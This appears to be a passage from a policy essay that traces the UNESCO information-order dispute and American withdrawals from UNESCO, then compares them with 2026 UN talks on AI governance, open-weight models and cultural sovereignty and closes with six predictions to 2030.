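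Choosing Tunis as host hurt the cause. Tunisia had been an early advocate of a new information order, and in 2005 it was still jailing people for what they published online. Police stopped activists from holding a parallel meeting, and attackers stabbed a French reporter who had been writing about the beating of human rights campaigners. When the Swiss president, Samuel Schmid, criticised states that imprison citizens for criticising them online, Tunisian television cut off his speech. These events reinforced the doubts of Western delegates who were already wary of giving governments more control over the internet.

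### What became of the imbalance

Tapio Varis, who had helped to measure television imports in the early 1970s, repeated the count in 1983. Imported programmes still filled about a third of the schedule on average, though broadcasters were trading more within their own regions. The debate over the new order had begun and ended between the two counts, with no visible effect on what people could watch.

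The larger changes came from markets and from a few rich governments. Brazil's Globo sold its serials to dozens of countries, and *Escrava Isaura*, about an enslaved woman, was a hit in China and Poland. STAR TV found that few Indians wanted to watch American programmes all day. Zee TV, launched by an Indian businessman on the same satellite in 1992, drew a much larger audience with programmes in Hindi, and STAR eventually switched to Hindi as well. A foreign satellite operating without Indian government approval thus gave Indian producers a market that the state monopoly had denied them. Defenders of free flow could reasonably claim this as a success, although Hindi had hundreds of millions of speakers in India, and small languages had no such market.

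News changed more slowly, because it loses money. Qatar's emir founded Al Jazeera in 1996 with about $137 million and hired many of the journalists from a BBC Arabic channel that had just closed. During the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, it became the first network based in a small Arab state to set the agenda for Western newsrooms. It interviewed dissidents from nearly every Arab country but was much gentler with Qatar's own rulers. China later spent far more on its state news agency and international television channel. Qatar and China therefore own two of the biggest new voices in world news, and neither has a free press at home.

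The cost of sending a message, one of the advocates' strongest complaints, is now hardly an issue. An email from New Delhi costs the same to send to Kabul as to London. United Press International, one of the four dominant agencies, went bankrupt twice, and the other three now compete with millions of people who can film an event and publish it themselves.

Those people mostly publish through a few companies. For most of the past fifteen years, Google has handled around nine in ten of the world's web searches, and more than three billion people use Facebook. A Kenyan can now reach an audience abroad without asking an editor in London, but software written in California, or in China for TikTok, determines how many people see what they publish. Unlike the news agencies of the 1970s, which were powerful because they supplied the news, the platforms supply hardly any and are powerful because they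 rank what others supply.

Governments have had some success against platforms without regulating content. In February 2016 India's telecommunications regulator banned telephone companies from charging different prices for different content, which stopped Facebook from offering Indians free access to a selection of websites it had approved. The rule applied to every company and left Indians free to use Facebook. Canada was less successful. When it passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay news publishers, Facebook's owner, Meta, removed news from its Canadian services.

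### American departures since 2003

On 31 October 2011, eight years after the United States rejoined UNESCO, members voted 107 to 14 to admit Palestine. Two American laws from the 1990s bar the government from funding any UN agency that does so. The Obama administration stopped paying at once, and in 2013 the country lost its vote in the General Conference because of its unpaid dues.

The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal on 12 October 2017. The State Department's announcement, *The United States Withdraws From UNESCO* (Nauert, 2017), cited mounting arrears, the need for fundamental reform and "continuing anti-Israel bias". Citing the arrears was odd, since the United States owed them because of laws Congress had passed. The United States and Israel both left on 31 December 2018.

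The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023 under the Biden administration, after Congress had allowed it to resume funding the organization. Officials argued that China had gained influence while the United States was absent, including over standards for artificial intelligence. UNESCO had adopted a recommendation on AI in 2021 without an American vote. Member states approved the return of the United States by 132 votes to 10, with China and Russia voting against.

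Two years after the return, on 22 July 2025, Bruce (2025) announced a third withdrawal for the State Department in *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural Organization*. She cited UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes", its attention to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which she called "a globalist, ideological agenda", and the admission of Palestine. She wrote that, under Article II(6) of UNESCO's constitution, the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026 and the country remains a full member until then. UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) gives the same date.

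| Notice | Membership ended | Main stated reasons | American share of the budget | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1983 | 31 December 1984 | Politicisation, hostility to a free press and free market, budget growth | 25% | October 2003 |
| October 2017 | 31 December 2018 | Arrears, need for reform, bias against Israel | 22% owed, nothing paid since 2011 | July 2023 |
| July 2025 | Due 31 December 2026 | Social causes, development goals, Palestine | 8% of all funds | |

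After its first exit from UNESCO, the United States no longer listed press freedom among its reasons for leaving. Its objection to Palestine's admission took that place, and *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) notes that Democratic administrations had also opposed the admission. The latest departure is part of a wider retreat from international bodies. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 of them, and in late September it notified the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group that it would withdraw, according to 凤凰网's *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026) ("America Will Withdraw"). UNESCO's conduct can therefore explain only part of the decision to leave.

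An American threat to leave also does UNESCO less financial harm than it once did. Audrey Azoulay, then its Director-General, said she had expected the announcement and prepared for it. American money now makes up 8% of UNESCO's funds, compared with 40% at some other UN agencies, and voluntary contributions have doubled since 2018. *Washington announces withdrawal from UNESCO, Azoulay* (2025), in the Italian art magazine Finestre sull'Arte, reports that she planned no redundancies. In 1984 an American notice of withdrawal could pressure UNESCO into setting up committees. By 2025 the organisation could manage without the money, so Washington had lost most of the bargaining power it gained from threatening to leave.

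Nicaragua's membership ends on the same day. Its government gave notice in May 2025, after UNESCO awarded its annual press freedom prize to *La Prensa*, a newspaper whose offices Nicaraguan police had seized and whose journalists now work in exile.

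## What the history predicts for AI

The United States will leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026, less than six months after the agency helped to run the first UN meeting on AI governance open to every member state. Before that meeting, some scholars had looked to the information order debate for advice about such talks. Two of them agree that its advocates had a fair complaint but disagree about why they failed, so they expect different things from the UN's talks on AI.

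### Two readings of the failure

Schoemaker (2026), in *Past Debates Over Satellite Broadcasting Hold Lessons for Dialogues on AI*, argues that the advocates of the new order had the right concerns and the wrong governance model. By taking the whole argument to one intergovernmental body, UNESCO, they gave their opponents a single target. Governments allied with media companies could lobby it, then discredit it and walk out when they did not get everything they wanted. He thinks a dense network of overlapping forums is harder to destroy.

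His example is a UN working group on data governance in Geneva, where companies, engineers and civil society groups help governments define terms such as "digital sovereignty". He wants the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and Switzerland's 2027 AI summit to add a separate track for citizens.

In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Cong called the information order an "unfailure", a word she took from work on its economic counterpart. The movement lost, but developing countries still have no satisfactory answer to its question of who owns the channels through which "free" information travels. She sees the American campaign for a free internet as a descendant of the free-flow doctrine, and today's claims to sovereignty over data as a response to the same inequality.

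Schoemaker blames the movement's failure on the Reagan administration, the media companies that backed it and a badly designed forum. Cong blames much of it on the movement itself. Its advocates trusted the state to act for everyone and mostly expected new technology to bring progress, so few of them objected when UN agencies shifted their focus from principles to transmitters and training. Schoemaker therefore proposes giving more kinds of people a seat in such forums. Cong notes that critics see these arrangements as a way of hiding unequal power, and she is more interested in groups that want to own and run the technology themselves.

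The record partly supports each of them. By 1982, American negotiators had won most of the arguments about the press inside the single forum that Schoemaker blames, so a different forum might not have changed much. The Internet Governance Forum, which is close to what he recommends, has survived for two decades, and the UN made it permanent in December 2025. But it cannot make binding decisions, so nobody powerful has needed to shut it down.

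Opening a forum to everyone can also favour those who already have power. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and its partners launched an AI commission of about 44 members, including heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. A citizens' track would be an inexpensive counterweight and is worth having, but it would not give Kenyans any control over a model.

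### Comparing the two disputes

| | Information order, 1973–85 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the technology | Four Western news agencies and a few satellite powers | American companies, followed by Chinese ones |
| Who demands change | The Non-Aligned Movement, with Soviet support | Most developing countries, with Chinese support; Europe on some points |
| Which forum | UNESCO, where each state had one vote on texts and budgets | The Global Dialogue, which makes no rules, and many smaller clubs |
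| What threat of exit | The United States could take away a quarter of UNESCO's budget | The United States can ignore the talks, and holds most of the technology they concern |
| What substitute is offered | Equipment and training | American technology packages, Chinese open-weight models, contracts with companies |

AI is at least as concentrated as international news was. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The present dispute differs from the earlier one in four other ways, enough to change what one should expect.

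Adapting a model costs far less than building a news service. Qatar's emir spent about $137 million to start Al Jazeera, more than 500 times what Votee AI spent on its Cantonese model. In 1976 a poor country could not make itself heard abroad on its own, so it needed a bloc and a UN agency. Today a government that wants a chatbot with its own tone and limits can pay for one without asking anyone. Adaptation achieves less than it seems to, since the extra training that Thai and Nordic developers gave Llama 3 did not measurably improve its knowledge of their countries. But it does give a government some control over how a model answers, and control over content was the issue that split UNESCO.

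UNESCO's debates were public, and editors could read and attack the drafts. AI companies now bargain with governments one at a time. When OpenAI discusses a special version of ChatGPT with one government, there may be no draft for anyone else to see, and other governments have no vote.

The United States also sets values for models through its rules on what federal agencies may buy, and it wants other governments to build their AI on American systems. New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, offered countries "real AI sovereignty" built on American technology. This makes a deal easier than it was at UNESCO, at least for governments content to buy American.

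The fourth difference is that some of the best alternatives to American models are Chinese and free to download. This difference probably matters most, because it affects what a government can do if it dislikes the American offer.

### A second supplier

In 1976, an editor who disliked the Western news agencies could take copy from TASS, the Soviet agency, but he would then be printing the Soviet government's account of the world and could do little to it except cut it. Today, a ministry in Nairobi that downloads an open-weight model can change how the model answers, and the developer cannot see what Kenyans ask it.

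Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says many countries face a choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private expert discussion in July 2026, in which several speakers said firms were turning to Chinese models, or mixing them with American ones, where the American models cost too much or were harder to get. Participants suggested that China had helped other countries more by releasing open-weight models than through diplomatic commitments.

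American policy has strengthened the case for a second supplier. After the government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group set up to secure supplies of chips and minerals, asked for reassurance that they would keep access to leading American models.

Open models help a government negotiate better terms with AI companies even if it never uses one. A minister who can fall back on a free model that is nearly as good does not have to accept whatever OpenAI proposes. But open models also weaken OpenAI's own rules. If the company refuses to make its model praise a king, his government can have engineers train an open-weight model to do it. Open weights therefore help a censor as much as they help Singapore's engineers. They also make a company's promises about the balance of facts a weaker safeguard than those promises would be if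 the company had no competitors.

Free models also come with values already in them. Chinese developers train their chatbots to meet China's content rules. Others can undo some of that training, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's model, but they first have to know what to look for. A small ministry that trains a free model in Swahili manners may leave the model's other values unchanged.

The supply of Chinese open-weight models is also uncertain. Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese companies, under commercial pressure, have begun to release some models in stages instead of publishing everything at once. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) recounts a bitter dispute over Chinese open-weight models in the US industry that July. If the best Chinese models became closed, the ministry in Nairobi would keep its copy, but that copy would slowly fall behind newer models.

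### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, along with a scientific panel to supply it with evidence. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the founding text as a lowest common denominator and adds that many governments stressed sovereignty when they adopted it. The United States stayed away from the launch that September, a day after Kratsios's speech to the Security Council.

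The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The EU's diplomatic service counted more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants (EEAS, *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, 2026). UNESCO, which had hosted the information order debate, helped organise its successor by coordinating the secretariat with the ITU, but this time UNESCO's members had nothing to vote on. The United Nations listed cultural and linguistic questions under the first of four proposed themes, alongside social, economic, ethical and technical ones.

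UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, a former antiquities minister of Egypt, made the strongest statement about culture. In ITU's press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), he said that AI must strengthen humanity's cultural and linguistic diversity "rather than erode" it, and that global governance was essential "to protect all voices". He did not say who should decide what answers a model gives people in any particular culture.

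Developing countries hardly raised cultural sovereignty. Uruguay spoke for China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. In the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for permanent help with skills and institutions, technology transfer, voluntary finance and better coordination among UN agencies. The statement mentions sovereignty once, in a sentence about respecting national circumstances and development priorities, and does not contain the words "culture" or "language". The group did want poorer countries to be able to adapt AI "to national contexts". In the 1970s, many of the same governments had put cultural identity near the centre of their case for a new information order.

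The consultations before the meeting support the same conclusion. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports the view of China's ambassador, Jia Guide, that sovereignty gives countries the right to choose AI products independently, "without being coerced into taking sides". This is a supplier's definition, because a country satisfies it if it may buy from Alibaba as freely as from OpenAI, whoever controls the model's answers about its government. Two weeks later China sent a paper to separate UN talks on digital security. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) presents that paper as a call for equality among states.

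*Reading between the lines*, from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that China uses "sovereignty" to promote state control in UN forums. That meaning is compatible with sovereignty as freedom of choice, because a government may freely choose a Chinese model in order to control the model's output.

European governments talked about sovereignty more openly than they had at UNESCO, but mostly in connection with computing infrastructure. In EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU's representative looked forward to "a sovereign AI ecosystem" of data centres and supercomputers and said the EU's rules were based on human rights. He also complained that AI draws on the work of artists and journalists who are not adequately paid for it. According to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*, the EU had warned in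 earlier preparatory talks that models trained mainly on a few languages give less accurate and more expensive answers in others.

The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of mostly Western governments that defends human rights online, also asked for multilingual and locally relevant AI, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. The coalition is one of the 66 bodies that President Trump ordered his government to leave. Rich democracies had already backed cultural diversity in the 2005 UNESCO convention. They now support much of what Mustapha Masmoudi wanted for information, but not the duties he wanted to place on its suppliers.

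Marianna Richardson, who works for an association of religious groups, describes proposals for cultural benchmarks in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (2026). These benchmarks would test how well a model serves a particular society. The argument was that most AI will flow from large developers to small users, so somebody has to check whether it suits those users. African representatives complained that visa refusals kept their experts away from such meetings. These absences would make it hard for their countries to help shape the benchmarks.

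The United States took part but sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, rather than a minister. By Richardson's account, she urged governments to use AI widely and to treat industry as a full partner in setting standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was more enthusiastic about the forum and told delegates that the UN, the ITU and UNESCO had essential roles. This difference recalls 1984, when American publishers and press-freedom groups wanted to stay in UNESCO and their government did not, although Microsoft also has a commercial motive because it has products to sell to those delegates.

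The meeting proposed a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a regulator above them. It did not produce a treaty or a code. Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on practical matters such as common terms, comparable risk categories, incident reports that work across borders, and tests in many languages. Of these, only the multilingual tests relate to culture.

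The scientific panel was just as careful. Its 40 members, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published a first report that covers culture among many other subjects. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence. The MacBride Commission had made 82, and governments fought over them for years. The panel has avoided that kind of fight, but anyone who wants a global rule will have to find the text elsewhere. The UN has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

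### A framework within a year

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He suggested they begin with safety measures, a system of testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the Global Dialogue and the panel should help build the framework, and that accountability had to extend to the companies, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

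The framework would deal with danger, so a country could sign it without accepting any position on whose values a model should express. It might still come close to the old argument over content. Guterres warned the Council that AI was accelerating the spread of falsehoods, and a rule against falsehoods requires somebody to decide what is false. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had proposed a declaration on AI and "information integrity" as one of six results for the Dialogue. Such a declaration would be the nearest equivalent to the media declaration of 1978, and a minister of information could use the word "integrity" to justify controlling content as easily as "responsibility".

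The summit's other results followed the Geneva pattern. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes how participants turned this into shared regional pools of computer chips and more investment in developing countries.

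A year is a short time by the standards of this history. Governments took eight years to agree on the media declaration and ten to adopt principles on satellite broadcasting, and neither text was binding. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, the day the American withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect. Chatham House points out that his successor cannot abolish the Dialogue but could neglect it.

Washington also has a rival plan. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the UN chief's appeal alongside the agreement Trump made with AI executives in September, which relies mainly on companies regulating themselves.

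Narrow agreements look more likely. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, an October 2026 review by the Center on International Cooperation, found that 128 of 194 speakers at that autumn's General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. Yet the firmest agreement it describes between the United States and China is a limited deal on AI incidents. Both governments want to know if a runaway system is attacking hospitals, but they have no similar shared interest in what a chatbot says about kings.

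The history supports six predictions for the years to the end of 2030.

### UN texts on AI and culture will bind nobody

Governments at UNESCO could agree on the media declaration of 1978 and the eleven considerations of 1980 because neither obliged them to do anything. Governments today have at least as much reason to be vague. A text that commits AI developers to anything would have little effect without the consent of the United States or China, and the two want different things from it. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which left culture out.

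UNESCO's 2005 convention shows that a binding text on culture is possible when rich democracies want one. Canada and France might therefore persuade UNESCO's members to extend it to AI, but the addition would probably be as weak as the original. The prediction will be wrong if the United States or China joins a treaty that comes into force and either gives states an enforceable say over how foreign models answer their citizens or forbids states to interfere with those answers.

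### Aid and contracts will stand in for rules

UNESCO's communication programme took the place of rules on the press after 1980, and it has averaged only about $3 million a year. The Digital Solidarity Fund of the 2000s did worse. The UN's December 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society had a similar outcome. *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*, published by DENIC, the registry for German internet addresses, explains that the Group of 77 and China insisted on a task force on finance, while the United States, the EU and Britain refused to create an independent new institution. The two sides settled on a task force inside the ITU, which the article calls a reasonable compromise but a very weak one.

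Contracts are likely to bring in more money than public aid. OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi cover ministries, schools and the state oil company, and no UN fund offers anything on that scale. But companies go where customers can pay, so contracts will probably do more for the Gulf than for Malawi. The Group of 77 now asks only for "voluntary" financing. A public international fund that spent $300 million a year on AI in poor countries, a hundred times the communication programme's yearly average, would show that the comparison was misleading.

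### The demanding countries will split over capacity and control

Masmoudi wanted duties for suppliers of information and Cees Hamelink wanted ownership of it, while many governments mainly wanted transmitters. Western countries could satisfy some of those governments cheaply.

Signs of a similar split are already visible. In 2025 the Group of 77 drew its red line over money, and its Geneva statement is almost entirely about capacity. China, Vietnam and Russia control content at home without needing the group's help. Membership of rival groups may widen the split. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting AI growth at the second Pax Silica summit. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that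 the new body had no Western members and few African ones, and it was described there as an exercise in optics.

China could weaken this prediction because it can offer governments both technology and control over content. The Soviet Union backed state control of the media in the 1970s but had little equipment that others wanted. A government can now download a capable Chinese model and set the model's values itself, so it doesn't have to choose between the two. If the Group of 77 made authority over model outputs a condition of its agreement to a major UN text, as it did with finance, that would show that today's coalition is more united than the one at UNESCO.

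### Contracts will settle content before treaties do

Governments have seldom waited for international rules before bargaining over content. In 1975, while diplomats were still negotiating about satellite broadcasts, Indira Gandhi's officials made foreign correspondents sign censorship agreements. In 1994 Rupert Murdoch's STAR TV dropped the BBC's news channel from its broadcasts to China, and Murdoch later admitted he had wanted to please the country's leaders. Google opened a censored search engine in China in 2006 and told users when it had removed results. It ended the arrangement in 2010, leaving people in mainland China with domestic search engines that followed the censors' rules.

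Google's notices resembled those OpenAI now promises, and they lasted only as long as Google was willing to stay. The evidence on AI is thinner. Nobody has confirmed that the reported Emirati version of ChatGPT exists, and the Saudi state need not bargain at all because it owns Humain. China's rule that its suppliers should obey local law abroad lets the customer's government decide on content from the start.

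This prediction is hard to check because outsiders can't tell a secret contract from no contract. Researchers could ask the same political questions of a model's global version and its government or school versions in about ten countries. If they found only the differences that published laws require, or if governments first agreed on limits to what companies may accept, contracts would have mattered less than the history suggests.

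### Washington will leave or ignore forums it does not need

The United States does not always leave a forum that votes against it. It stayed after the General Assembly outvoted it on satellites in 1972, and again after UNESCO did so on cultural diversity in 2005. It left UNESCO in 1984 after deciding that the organization gave it nothing it could not get elsewhere.

The United States already treats AI forums differently in this way. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. It still sent a low-level delegation to Geneva in July. In September Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the ITU, where American companies need radio frequencies and satellite orbits, the United States bargains instead. According to CircleID's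 *Internet Governance*, it has proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the agency's AI resolution and barring the ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

American officials are most active where they can set the agenda. At the Pax Silica summit, the State Department's Jacob Helberg proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning taking part in new inventions, as a better aim than owning every layer of the technology. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) carries his speech. In September, ministers from the G20, the group of large economies that includes China, issued a statement in favour of innovation. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents it as the American answer to Shanghai.

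A different president could change this after January 2029, since both American returns to UNESCO followed a change of government or foreign policy at home. The prediction would be wrong if the General Assembly adopted AI rules over American objections and the same administration then sent cabinet members to the next session to help carry them out.

### New suppliers will change more than resolutions do

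Brazil's own satellites, free American satellite images and Zee TV's Hindi programmes did more for developing countries than any UN text on satellites. Each came from a new supplier or from an existing one that stopped charging.

Open-weight models are the most likely source of a similar change. The countries that gain first will probably be those with a widely spoken language, some engineers and a government willing to fund the work. Hindi, Arabic and Korean should therefore benefit before Quechua, although Te Hiku Media has shown that a small language can also benefit if its speakers organise.

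This prediction is the least certain of the six, because it depends on decisions by a few Chinese companies and on whether governments let people use those companies' models. If the best open-weight models lag several years behind the closed ones by 2030, most countries would be renting models from one or two foreign companies, and their governments would have the same reason the Non-Aligned Movement had in 1976 to demand rules.
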